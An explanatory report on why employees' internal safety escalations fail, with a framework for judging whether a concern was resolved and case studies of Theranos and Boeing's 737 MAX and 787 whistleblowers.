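# Why internal escalation fails before insiders go public about technology risks

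## What internal escalation is and when it counts as having failed

Internal escalation means taking a concern to someone higher up, or to a special office inside the organisation, when normal working discussion has not settled it. In companies that make aircraft, medicines, medical tests or software, employees ordinarily raise safety concerns this way, because they are usually the first to see a failed test or a missing check. Many public disputes about technology risks start with internal escalation. The great majority of workers who speak up do so internally first, according to *Why Public Whistleblowers?*, a business-school professor's introduction to a book about insiders whose names became public.

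On April 11, 2014, eight months into his job at the blood-testing start-up Theranos, Tyler Shultz emailed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, accusing the company of manipulating its research and carrying on when quality-control checks had failed. Holmes passed the email to the company's president, Sunny Balwani, who sent Shultz a scornful reply suggesting that he understood neither laboratory work nor simple mathematics, according to KFF Health News's *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016). Shultz also warned his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, who was a Theranos director, and sent an anonymous complaint to New York officials, according to Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family* (2016). He resigned and became a source for the Wall Street Journal's 2015 exposé. The reporter, John Carreyrou, later said that he could not have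 broken the story without Shultz and two other insiders, Michigan Public (2022) reported.

Shultz's case raises three questions that are easy to confuse, though in many disputes their answers differ: whether he was right, whether anyone properly examined what he said, and whether the company punished him for saying it. Holmes's later conviction for fraud bears on the first. On the second, Balwani replied that Shultz did not understand the science. That might have been true of a junior employee, but it does not settle whether the quality checks had failed. On the third, Dark Daily's *Theranos Whistleblower Tyler Shultz Celebrates Former CEO Elizabeth Holmes Guilty Verdict* (2022) reports that his email brought an insult, and that the threats of lawsuits came after he had gone to regulators and the press.

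### Channels and ways out

A channel is any route by which a concern can travel inside an organisation. The most common is the employee's own manager. Larger companies also have a compliance office, which checks whether the company follows laws and its own rules and usually runs a telephone or web hotline for reporting concerns. An outside contractor often operates the hotline but passes each report back to the company. U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, a research review by an anti-corruption centre, therefore treats such a hotline as an extension of the internal channels. The review also distinguishes confidential systems, in which the recipient knows who the reporter is and needs consent to reveal it, from anonymous ones, in which nobody knows. In technical work, the contents of an anonymous report can still help identify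 the reporter. If only four engineers have seen the test data, a report that quotes the data narrows the possible reporters to those four.

An ombudsperson stands outside the chain of command, hears concerns in confidence and helps to settle them. The International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) lists the profession's principles as independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. Informality limits what an ombudsperson can do. Under the American Political Science Association's *Ombuds Code of Ethics*, the ombudsperson takes no part in any formal procedure about the concern, and breaks confidence only where there appears to be an imminent risk of serious harm. An older version of the profession's standards, from the International Ombudsman Association, leaves it to the ombudsperson alone to decide whether and how to act. An ombudsperson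 can therefore advise a worried engineer or carry a message upward, but usually cannot order a new test or stop a launch. A board committee, which is a small group of directors responsible for one subject such as audit, risk or safety, has real power over management but gets most of its information about the company from management.

An employee can also abandon internal channels in several ways. An external report goes to a regulator, a court, the police or a legislature. Going public means telling the press or the public at large, under one's own name or anonymously. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential material, usually made anonymously to the press. Or the employee can resign, with or without giving the reason. "Whistleblowing" is too loose a word for all this. Reeder's *Proceeding Legally* (2017) counted twenty-two distinct modern definitions of it. The one researchers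 use most, from Near and Miceli (1985), covers disclosure to anyone "able to effect action", as quoted in *The Sound of Silence*, a paper published by Canada's public sector integrity commissioner. By that definition Shultz was a whistleblower both when he wrote to Holmes and when he talked to Carreyrou, but this report needs to explain the difference between reporting internally and going to the press.

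The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organisation going wrong can leave it (exit) or try to change it by speaking up (voice), and loyalty affects which they choose. Loyal members put off leaving, which gives voice more time to work. The threat of leaving can make managers listen, but where leaving is easy, the most critical people may go first, and the organisation loses those who would have complained most effectively. Internal escalation is voice, and resignation is exit. Going public fits less neatly because it is voice aimed at an outside audience, sometimes by people who have already left and sometimes by people who still hope to stay. Loyalty can lead an engineer to keep arguing through the proper channels for years or to stay quiet.

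### The steps a concern must pass

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guideline *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021) divides the handling of a report into four steps: receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. A concern can be dropped before a report arrives or raised again after the organisation closes the case, so a longer sequence is more useful for finding where escalation failed.

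1. Someone notices the problem. This breaks when the evidence lies in pieces across several teams, or when a bad practice has gone on for so long that it looks normal.
2. Someone reports it. Most workers who meet serious wrongdoing stay silent, according to *Why Public Whistleblowers?*. Fear of reprisals is a common reason, U4 found, and so are loyalty to colleagues and distrust of the channel. A report can also be so softened that the reader misses the danger.
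3. The report reaches someone who can deal with it. It may instead reach the manager whose decision it attacks, or land in a system built for workplace grievances, where nobody can read a test result.
4. Competent people examine it. This breaks when the investigators lack the expertise or depend on the people under suspicion. They may also answer an easier question, such as whether anybody broke a rule, when the concern was that a part would fail.
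5. Someone with authority decides. Where several offices can advise and none can rule, the launch date may arrive first and settle the matter by default.
6. The organisation acts on the decision. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), its law on protecting people who report breaches, allows in its preamble for the case in which an internal enquiry confirms the breach and no appropriate action follows.
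7. The reporter gets an answer. The Directive sets a limit of seven days for acknowledging a report and three months after that for feedback, which must include the grounds for whatever the company did. Some specialists find this far too slow for dangers to public health, and U4 cites food and drug companies that acknowledge a report and take concrete measures within 24 hours.
8. If need be, the reporter appeals to somebody who did not give the first answer. This breaks when the appeal returns to the same desk, or when there is nowhere to send it.

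Formal rules most easily leave out the last step, an internal appeal. The European Union's minimum requirements for internal procedures do not include one, though they do require companies to explain how to report to the authorities. If a company does only the minimum, an employee who thinks its answer is wrong has no further internal option, and the next step is to go to a regulator.

Failures at different steps can look the same to the person who reported a concern. They may hear nothing because nobody opened the report, because specialists are still studying it carefully, or because the company fixed the problem without telling them. Employees may raise an issue with their employer twice but rarely a third time if nothing happens, according to research by the British whistleblowing charity Protect that U4 cites. A company can therefore handle the substance of a concern well and still lose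 the reporter at the seventh step.

### The test for a resolved concern

A concern is resolved when competent people with the power to act and no stake in the answer have examined it and closed it in time, giving their reasons, even if the reporter disagrees. Internal escalation has failed when the reporter has used it and the concern is not resolved.

Most of this has a counterpart in European law. The European Union requires companies with 50 or more workers to name an impartial person or department competent to follow up on reports, and its definition of follow-up includes closing the procedure. The preamble gives lack of sufficient evidence as one proper ground for closing. It also calls for "objective criteria" in judging whether public authorities have dealt with a report appropriately, and adds that a decision to do nothing more about a clearly minor breach can be appropriate. The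 reporter's satisfaction is not among the criteria. The test above goes further than the Directive in two respects. It requires that the examiners, or someone they answer to, can change the product or stop the work, and it applies to concerns that involve no breach of law. In many warnings about a new technology, the engineer alleges only that the risk is too high, not that anyone broke a rule.

Whether an internal channel worked depends on how the company examined and answered the concern, not on whether the employee was satisfied or turned out to be right. Suppose an engineer believes that a battery pack will overheat. A test team that does not report to the battery programme runs 200 packs and finds all of them within the limit. After three weeks, it sends her its data and reasoning, along with the head of safety's decision to go ahead. Her concern has been resolved, even though she thinks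 the test was too gentle and remains unhappy. If no one had run a test and her manager had told her "we've looked at it", the channel would have failed, even if the battery later proved safe.

A reporter may be dissatisfied with a sound process for ordinary reasons. She may have seen only part of the evidence, or she may accept every measurement but weigh the risk differently from the person responsible for the decision. Privacy and data protection law may also prevent the company from telling her everything it found, which is why U4 says those who run a reporting channel should warn reporters early about what they will not hear. A reporter's satisfaction is also weak evidence that the process was sound, since a kind conversation with a senior person can reassure an employee even when nobody has checked anything.

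The weak point of the test is the phrase "no stake in the answer". Every employee has some interest in the company's success, and directors often hold its shares, so a strict reading would disqualify every internal examiner. A workable reading requires only that the examiner did not make the decision under challenge and is not responsible for the schedule or revenue that a different answer would hurt. People could still disagree about whether a particular examiner qualifies.

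Someone who goes straight to a regulator has not tested the internal channel, so an external report does not prove that internal escalation failed. The European Union recognises cases in which nobody could reasonably expect internal channels to work, such as when the person ultimately responsible is involved in the breach, evidence might disappear, or people's safety requires urgent action.

### Why public cases overstate failure

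Suppose that 1,000 employees at a company each raise a concern. The company resolves 900 of the concerns and fails to resolve 100, and 20 of the employees with unresolved concerns go public. (The numbers are invented.) A newspaper reader sees only those 20 cases, and the internal channel failed in all of them. The failure rate is therefore 100 per cent among public cases but 10 per cent among all concerns. The reader can be right about each case and still overestimate how often the channel fails, because the employees whose concerns were resolved did not go public.

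The reader also cannot work out the true rate from the 20 public cases. A much worse company that resolved only 500 concerns, and saw 20 of the other 500 employees go public, would look the same to the reader.

The same problem affects explanations of why escalation fails. Suppose that in 16 of the 20 public cases the concern went first to the manager whose decision it challenged, and that the same proportion holds for all 100 unresolved concerns, so that 80 of them took this route. Whether the route did any harm still depends on how many of the 900 resolved concerns took it, and no newspaper has covered those. If 720 did, the route made no difference, because 10% of concerns went unresolved with or without it. If only 90 did, nearly half of the concerns that took the route went unresolved, compared with about 2% of the others.

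| Resolved concerns that went first to the responsible manager | Failure rate on that route | Failure rate on all other routes |
|---|---|---|
| 720 of 900 | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| 90 of 900 | 80 of 170 (47%) | 20 of 830 (2.4%) |

Real cases differ from the example in at least two ways. First, some people go public even though the company resolved their concern. If five of the 900 did so, there would be 25 public cases, and in a fifth of them the company would be right to say it had dealt with the matter properly. Second, the 20 are not a random draw from the 100. The professor who wrote *Why Public Whistleblowers?* once argued that whether an insider gets a hearing is largely luck, depending on what excites the media and angers the public at the time. A lawyer who represents whistleblowers objected that it is strategy. On either view, the cases that reach the public differ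 from those that don't in ways that have little to do with how the company handled them. Figures from support organisations have a similar selection problem. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Protect estimated from calls to its helpline that employers had completely ignored two in every five virus-related concerns that workers raised internally, but people whose employer fixed the problem have less reason to call.

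One well-documented case is still enough to show that a certain kind of failure is possible, and to refute a company's claim that its channel always works. Emails, sworn testimony and investigators' findings can establish who received a warning and when, and so at which of the eight steps it stopped. But cases alone cannot show how often channels fail or which channel design works better. That requires knowing about the 900 as well, and they leave few traces outside the company's own files.

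## Boeing, 2012 to 2019: warnings about the 737 MAX that reached the top

Many of Boeing's internal files did become public. After two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from the company, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The committee's Democratic staff used them to write *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It quotes emails, meeting minutes and interviews at length, so a reader can trace several warnings from person to person.

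The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read falsely high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. It did so more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Most MAX pilots had not known MCAS existed, because Boeing had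 obtained the FAA's permission to leave it out of the flight manual.

### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson, a retired Navy captain, was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing builds the 737. He warned about how Boeing was building the MAX, which he had no part in designing. In early 2018 parts began arriving late. *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (Pierson, 2019), his written testimony to Congress, reports that after that, more than ten times the normal number of jobs were behind schedule, overtime ran to more than twice the planned amount, and quality problems rose by over 30%. Meanwhile, Boeing was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52.

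On June 9, 2018, Pierson skipped several layers of management and emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme. He wrote that exhausted employees were bypassing established procedures under schedule pressure, and that Boeing risked building hidden hazards into its aircraft. Thirty-eight unfinished aircraft were parked outside the factory, and he asked Campbell to stop the line until the workers caught up. Campbell replied early the next morning that quality came before schedule and that people needed time off to recover, but he did not mention stopping the line.

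Pierson needed five weeks and another email to get a meeting with Campbell. By Pierson's account, Campbell said at the July 18 meeting that he could not stop production. Pierson objected that he had seen the armed forces halt operations over lesser safety problems, and Campbell replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Campbell did promise to have engineering and quality staff analyse whether factory conditions had created risks that Boeing ought to disclose to airlines. Pierson recorded the promise in an email the next day. Campbell replied that he was already taking action but listed no measures, according to the House committee. Pierson took early retirement on August 1, and as far as he knows Boeing never acted on his recommendations.

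Within a day, his warning had reached someone with the power to act, which is further than most concerns get. But Campbell was also responsible for producing 52 aircraft a month, and he turned down the main request before anyone had examined the claim behind it.

Lion Air's aircraft had come out of the Renton factory that same summer. After the crash, Pierson, who had left Boeing by then, wanted to speak to the Boeing staff assisting the investigators. He called Boeing's communications office for weeks without success, so on December 19 he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. A Boeing lawyer called him back on January 7, 2019. Pierson says it was Michael Luttig, the general counsel, but the House committee says it was Padraic Fennelly, an assistant general counsel.

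In a second call, on January 21, Luttig told Pierson that all the 737s in service had been thoroughly inspected after manufacture. He then asked how Pierson would investigate. Pierson proposed a "non-advocate review", in which specialists from several departments who did not have to defend the programme would examine the quality data and interview factory employees. He repeated the idea to both lawyers the next day and put it in writing, and on February 7 he sent them a long list of specific problems. Fennelly replied on February 14 that Boeing had considered the information and had "seen nothing" in its data to suggest embedded quality or safety issues.

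Boeing answered within two months of the letter to Muilenburg, but the matter stayed with its legal department. Lawyers are not the right people to judge a wiring test, and after a fatal crash they have the company's liability to think about. The review Pierson proposed would have met most of the conditions for resolving a concern, since its members would have had technical knowledge and no stake in the answer. Pierson came to believe that the two lawyers wanted to placate him. He mentions no interviews with factory employees before Fennelly's reply.

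On February 19 Pierson sent every board member a four-page letter, asking them to look into the factory and to share his concerns with the FAA, the Indonesian authorities and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes for the US government. None of them answered. Nineteen days later the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and on March 12 Pierson wrote again to say that he was going to the regulators himself. David Calhoun, one of the directors he wrote to, later succeeded Muilenburg as chief executive.

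The authorities were not much quicker to respond. An NTSB investigator who was responsible only for the Ethiopian crash interviewed Pierson by telephone on June 26, 2019, having estimated that 15 minutes would be enough. On August 6 the NTSB's managing director wrote that Pierson's concerns "fall outside the scope" of the agency's role in the MAX investigations. The FAA treated his letter of September 17 as a report to its safety hotline, and the transportation secretary did not reply. Pierson testified publicly on December 11, at a hearing where members of both parties pressed the FAA's administrator. By March 2020 the FAA had interviewed Pierson for three hours and questioned more than a dozen Renton employees, the House committee reported. But in August 2020 a witness at the top of Pierson's list told him that the FAA had still not called.

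| Period | Recipient | Who examined the claim | Where the attempt stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to July 2018 | General manager of the 737 programme | Nobody, as far as Pierson knows | The manager refused to stop the line, and Pierson never saw the promised analysis |
| November to December 2018 | Communications office | Nobody | The office never put him in touch with the staff assisting the crash inquiry |
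| December 2018 to February 2019 | Chief executive, then the company's lawyers | Boeing, from its own data | Boeing found no problem and did not adopt the independent review |
| February to March 2019 | Board of directors | Nobody, as far as Pierson knows | No reply |
| March to August 2019 | NTSB | One investigator, for the Ethiopian crash only | The NTSB ruled the factory outside its role |
| September 2019 to March 2020 | FAA | FAA staff, through interviews in the factory | The interviews came only after pressure from Congress |

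### Whether the factory had anything to do with the crashes

Investigators traced both crashes to MCAS acting on false sensor readings. The House committee mostly sided with Pierson but found no evidence that the production problems he identified had contributed to either crash. Fox Business' *Boeing 737 whistleblower* reported that Boeing called any such link "completely unfounded". Pierson argues that the false sensor readings came before the MCAS failure, and that nobody had asked whether bad work at Renton caused them.

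One weakness of this theory is that the sensor that misled MCAS on the fatal Lion Air flight was a refurbished part from a repair shop in Florida, which a mechanic in Indonesia had fitted the day before. The airline had already removed another sensor as defective, and that one may well be relevant to Pierson's point. The Ethiopian case is more contested. In their final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed the false readings on electrical faults dating from production. The NTSB publicly disagreed and thought that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. Pierson also counted 13 other safety incidents on young MAX aircraft, which together with the crashes amounted to 4% of those delivered. He acknowledged that he could not compare this with the figure for other models, and without that comparison it is weak evidence about the factory.

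His narrower claim, that the factory was in serious trouble, is better supported. By early September 2018 it was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule, according to press reports that the House committee cites, and Boeing had brought back some 600 retired employees to help. Muilenburg told Congress in October 2019 that Pierson had "raised some good concerns". He said that Boeing had looked at each production stop in the factory, added quality checkpoints and reported back to Pierson on issues it thought it had already dealt with. Pierson says he never received any such information. Muilenburg may have had the February 14 email in mind. If so, the two disagree about what counts as an answer. Muilenburg confirmed that Boeing had not slowed the line in response to Pierson's warnings. Boeing cut production after the second crash and suspended it in January 2020, but it attributed the suspension to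 the prolonged grounding and its stock of some 400 undelivered aircraft.

As for punishment, Pierson describes none. He left by choice, out of frustration, several years before he had meant to.

### The ten-second test result

The warning that reached the chief executive and the board concerned a cause that investigators never agreed on. Boeing engineers had asked about MCAS itself years before the crashes, but their questions did not reach nearly as high a level in the company.

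The House committee found that on November 1, 2012, an engineer in the group responsible for the MAX's stability and control emailed two test pilots about a recent flight simulator session, which had tested what would happen if the stabiliser started moving on its own during a tight turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the fault and stopped it in about four seconds. Another took more than ten, and found the condition "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing could assume that trained pilots would react quickly enough and rate the failure as "hazardous", or whether some would not and the rating should perhaps "step up to catastrophic".

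The choice of hazard rating affected the design. The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, and under its guidance no single component's failure should be able to cause one. Boeing could hardly have defended an MCAS that depended on a single sensor under that rating. It kept the lower rating, which did not require a second sensor, and assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In six internal documents on MCAS, issued between 2015 and 2018, Boeing repeated that a reaction time of more than ten seconds had proved catastrophic.

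Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He told the committee's staff in 2020 that he had learned of the ten-second result only while preparing for their interview. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, had not heard of the result either. Part of the explanation is how Boeing organised its engineers. Teal said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me", as they reported to the heads of their own disciplines and not directly to him.

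The result did not reach the regulator either. At least four of the Boeing employees who prepared, approved or received the six documents had authority to act for the FAA. The committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. Boeing could find no record of sharing the documents, though the committee accepted that no rule had required Boeing to disclose the result.

The engineer who wrote the 2012 email was asking the right specialists a routine question, and nothing in the committee's account suggests that he took it higher. A second engineer, who was also one of the FAA's representatives, pursued the subject for longer. In December 2015 this engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Then, on June 13, 2016, a test pilot found MCAS working against him when he tried to trim the aircraft, or adjust it to hold its attitude. The second engineer recommended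 further study through Boeing's defect-tracking system, and one of the test pilots entered the problem there. Someone else asked by email what MCAS would do if its sensor data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that it would shut down immediately.

A review meeting settled the matter on June 22, nine days after it was raised. The participants agreed on an easy adjustment for the trim problem. They concluded that other systems would also react to a false sensor reading, that MCAS was minor in comparison, and that no redesign was needed. They also saw no need for more flight tests.

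Boeing told the committee that a group of technical experts and pilots had considered whether a faulty sensor could set off MCAS repeatedly, and had judged that the crew could manage it with well-understood techniques. That judgment rested on an assumption about pilots that the group did not test, though the concern appeared resolved because knowledgeable people had promptly given a reason. The NTSB later found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had covered the many simultaneous alarms that a failed sensor would set off alongside MCAS. The minutes also record "no real requirement violation", which is easier to establish than safety. Boeing kept the reasoning about repeated activation in an email, outside the formal certification records, so a later reviewer would have had trouble finding and challenging it.

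After the Lion Air crash, the FAA projected as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected MCAS. It assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond successfully within ten seconds. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, disclosed the projection at the hearing where Pierson testified, according to the transcript in the committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

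### Curtis Ewbank's airspeed proposal

Another safety idea did reach Teal, and he turned it down. An airliner normally measures its airspeed with small tubes on the nose. If they fail, the crew may not realise how fast or slow they are flying and can lose control. "Synthetic airspeed" is a backup that computes the speed from other data, such as satellite positioning, the last known wind and the angle of attack. Boeing already had it on the 787, and Curtis Ewbank, then a Boeing engineer, wanted it on the 737. The House committee tells his story without naming him, but he later allowed his name to appear in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021).

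In February 2013, before Ewbank's group set out its case, a Boeing technical pilot objected that making synthetic airspeed standard would probably endanger a central aim of the programme, which was to let pilots of older 737s move to the MAX without simulator training. An internal paper of March 3, 2014, nevertheless recommended it for the 737 at the next suitable software update. It was one of eight proposed changes meant to prevent accidents in which a crew loses control. Such accidents on Boeing aircraft had killed 1,493 people on board between 2002 and 2011. According to press accounts of Ewbank's complaint that the House committee cites, engineers raised the idea with managers three times. Managers rejected it over cost and training, and Teal made the final decision.

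Ewbank filed an internal ethics complaint only after the crashes. He alleged that managers cared more about cost and schedule than about safety, and that Boeing had hidden data on in-flight incidents from European regulators. He also wrote that "the fear of retaliation is high, despite all official assurances". He recalled in a June 2020 letter to the Senate that a manager had told him in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Leverkuhn told the House committee's staff that he first learned of the proposal from the press. He said Boeing had a very detailed process for considering changes and sometimes turned them down because of schedule, cost or "functionality that wasn't required".

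Leverkuhn has a point, because every aircraft leaves out some equipment that would make it a little safer, and somebody has to weigh the benefit against the price. It is also unclear how much synthetic airspeed would have helped. The House committee thought the system might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed, but the Ethiopian crew diagnosed the problem correctly without it and still crashed. The problem is that Teal weighed the benefit against the price while also answering for the programme's schedule. Boeing gave him restricted stock after the MAX's first flight in 2016, partly for keeping to that schedule. Someone outside the programme could have corrected Teal if he was wrong about the risk, but the committee's account doesn't show Ewbank successfully appealing to anyone there before the crashes.

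The ten-second result and the airspeed proposal therefore failed to change the design for different reasons. If Teal had known about the slow pilot when he approved MCAS, he might have asked for a second sensor. He did know about the synthetic airspeed proposal, but he was also responsible for the schedule it threatened, so better communication would have changed nothing.

### Pressure on the FAA's representatives inside Boeing

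Some Boeing employees held positions that should have made them less dependent on the programme. The FAA lets certain employees of a manufacturer, called authorised representatives, check on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules, though the manufacturer still pays them. In November 2016, when work to certify the MAX was at its busiest, Boeing surveyed these employees about "undue pressure", and more than 520 took part. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee.

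Some 39% of respondents, roughly 200 people, said they had experienced undue pressure, and four in five of them had experienced it more than once. In their comments, employees mentioned heavy workloads, schedule pressure and confusion about being both an expert for Boeing and a representative of the FAA. The figures reflect employees' perceptions and do not show how often the pressure led anyone to approve something unsafe. Still, 29% of respondents worried about what would happen to them if they reported such pressure.

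When a member of Congress asked Muilenburg about the survey in October 2019, he replied that 97% of the employees understood the process for reporting undue pressure. That is consistent with the 29%, because an employee can know how to report pressure and still expect to suffer for doing so. John Hamilton, then the chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told the same hearing that managers had regular training on how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited the company's follow-up and agreed with it. Muilenburg conceded that Boeing faced competitive pressure every day but said that it "never takes priority over safety".

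The problem continued after both crashes. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation reported that in 2021 the FAA office that supervises Boeing was again investigating undue pressure on the representatives. The office had 25 engineers and technical managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing engineers acting for the agency. Employees who distrusted Boeing's internal channels, including the reporting system it built after the crashes, could not count on anyone at the FAA having time to listen.

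## Boeing since 2020: the Speak Up system and two reports about the 787

In 2019, after the two crashes, Boeing launched Speak Up, a web portal where employees can report concerns about product safety, production quality, workplace safety and ethics without going through their managers. They can report confidentially or anonymously, and the FAA's representatives inside Boeing can use the portal to report undue pressure. Boeing also announced that year that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer, and the board set up a permanent committee on aerospace safety, which had not existed when Pierson wrote to the board.

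### How Speak Up handles a report

For several years, a report filed through the Speak Up portal could still reach the people it criticised. Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at the Renton factory, handles parts that do not meet their specifications. He alleges that in August 2023 a senior figure on the 737 MAX programme told staff to cancel and delete the records of such parts. Mohawk feared that workers were installing the parts in aircraft, and he filed a Speak Up report. He says that months passed without apparent action, and that Boeing then sent the report to the managers he had complained about. His account appears in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024).

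Boeing changed the procedure in 2024. According to its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), Boeing no longer assigns a report to the reporter's direct manager, which it says ensures that a "third party" evaluates each concern. It has also trained everyone involved in handling reports and given reporters a private dashboard that shows the status of their reports. But the rule, as Boeing describes it, excludes only the direct manager. Someone more senior in the same programme could still receive the report, and Mohawk's complaint was about several managers.

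Boeing's *Privacy Notice concerning our Ethics Anonymous Web Portal Data Processing Activity* lists who may receive the personal data in a report made through its anonymous ethics portal. The recipients are authorised staff in nine departments, including human resources, labour relations, the department that disciplines employees and the office that administers the FAA's representatives. Reporters can withhold their names, but those who have to describe a particular test or part may still worry that staff in these departments could identify them.

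Anonymity also makes a vague report harder to investigate, because Boeing does not contact anonymous reporters directly. They have to return to the portal for updates. In the year to October 2025, Boeing's ethics office received 4,624 requests for an investigation, of which 3,324 contained enough information to investigate, according to Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026). The other 1,300, or 28%, did not. Boeing does not say how many of those were anonymous.

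### What the expert panel found

Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture in 2020, and the FAA convened a panel of 24 experts in March 2023. The panel included experts from NASA, the FAA, airlines, other manufacturers, universities and unions, including the two that represent Boeing's machinists and engineers. Over the following year, it read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and the unions, and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour. It published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

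The panel found that employees doubted Speak Up would keep them anonymous and did not understand when to use each of Boeing's several reporting systems. They preferred to tell their managers instead. This is often sensible, since a manager may be able to fix a problem the same day. But the panel could not verify that Boeing recorded and resolved these concerns systematically, and many never reached its safety management system, the company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. If mechanics at five sites each report the same fault to their own manager, each manager may see only a minor local problem.

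Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer on the panel, described something similar on the factory floor. Workers told him the problem they found most often was debris left inside aircraft. They reported it and cleaned it out but did not trace its source, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* (2024).

Even employees who used the formal systems did not always hear what came of their reports. The panel also learned that some employees hesitated to report because managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline might also investigate safety reports, including those from their own chain of command. Tracy Dillinger, a NASA safety-culture specialist on the panel, told a Senate hearing that 95% of respondents to one survey did not know who the chief of safety was, according to the transcript published with Cantwell's *Opening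 Statement* (2024). An employee who is unhappy with a manager's answer needs to know whom to approach next.

The panel relied mainly on interviews and rarely gave numbers, so its report cannot show what proportion of employees distrusted Speak Up. Not all its members were detached. De Luis had lost his sister in one of the MAX crashes, and Rich Plunkett, an official of the engineers' union, was pressing Boeing to give the union a part in safety reporting (Plunkett and Anderson, 2024, *Status report*). On the other hand, some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

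Boeing's own conduct is better evidence that the main findings were right. Koenig (2024) reported in *Boeing safety ‘disconnect’ ripped in scathing report* that the company said at the time there was "more work to do". That year Boeing changed how Speak Up handled confidentiality, feedback and the choice of investigator, and it says employees had asked for the first two changes.

The panel wanted every Boeing site to have an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the company, the union and the FAA see each report and the reporter is protected from punishment. Boeing already had one with the machinists in Washington state. The engineers' union proposed another in January 2024. Boeing made a counter-offer, which Plunkett and Anderson complained would have severely limited how much of Speak Up the union and the FAA could see.

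### The ombudsperson for the FAA's representatives

The FAA's representatives at Boeing have a separate channel, an ombudsperson role that Boeing created in 2022 to advise and assist them as a neutral third party. According to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2022* (2022), the ombudsperson reported to the chief aerospace safety officer, who is part of management. By 2025 the office was also reporting twice a year to the board's safety committee.

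The expert panel listed the ombudsperson in a timeline of Boeing's reforms but never assessed whether the office worked. It did find that the representatives still had reason to worry. Some told the panel that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. Company supervisors with power over a representative's pay and career also took part in the yearly audit of that person's work for the FAA. The panel recommended a transparent process for judging retaliation complaints, which an ombudsperson who only advises and assists cannot provide.

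The best evidence of improvement is a yearly survey of the representatives, which an outside company runs under FAA oversight. The share who had perceived interference in the previous 12 months fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. The 2024 figure represents a little over 50 people, since more than 900 were invited and 67% responded. Boeing reports a statistically significant improvement between the 2022 survey and the 2025 survey, which had a 62% response rate.

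The ombudsperson may deserve some of the credit, but Boeing also changed the representatives' chain of command in the same period. They now report to an engineering leader with certification experience instead of the head of their programme, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Boeing's Internal Safety Plan*. The people most afraid of reprisals may also be among the third who did not respond to the survey. In 2024, more than 99% of respondents said they would know how to report interference or where to find out. Like Muilenburg's similar figure in 2019, this does not show that they felt safe reporting it.

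### Two reports about the 787

Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, believed that workers were forcing sections of the 787's fuselage together and leaving gaps between them unfilled, and that the resulting stress could shorten an aircraft's life. Boeing is supposed to fill gaps above a certain size with thin pieces called shims. Salehpour took his concerns to the FAA, and in April 2024 he testified to the Senate. Fortune (2024) reported that he said he "was ignored", was "told not to create delays" and "was told, frankly, to shut up". He also alleged retaliation.

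Boeing rejected Salehpour's conclusion about the aircraft's strength and pointed to fatigue tests that went far beyond the 787's planned life. It had also stopped delivering 787s for much of 2021 and 2022, partly because of gaps like these, so Boeing and the FAA had certainly examined the gaps in general. That doesn't show that anyone independent inside Boeing had examined Salehpour's own evidence, and he says his managers did not want to hear about it. If his account is fair, the internal reporting channel failed even if the aircraft are sound.

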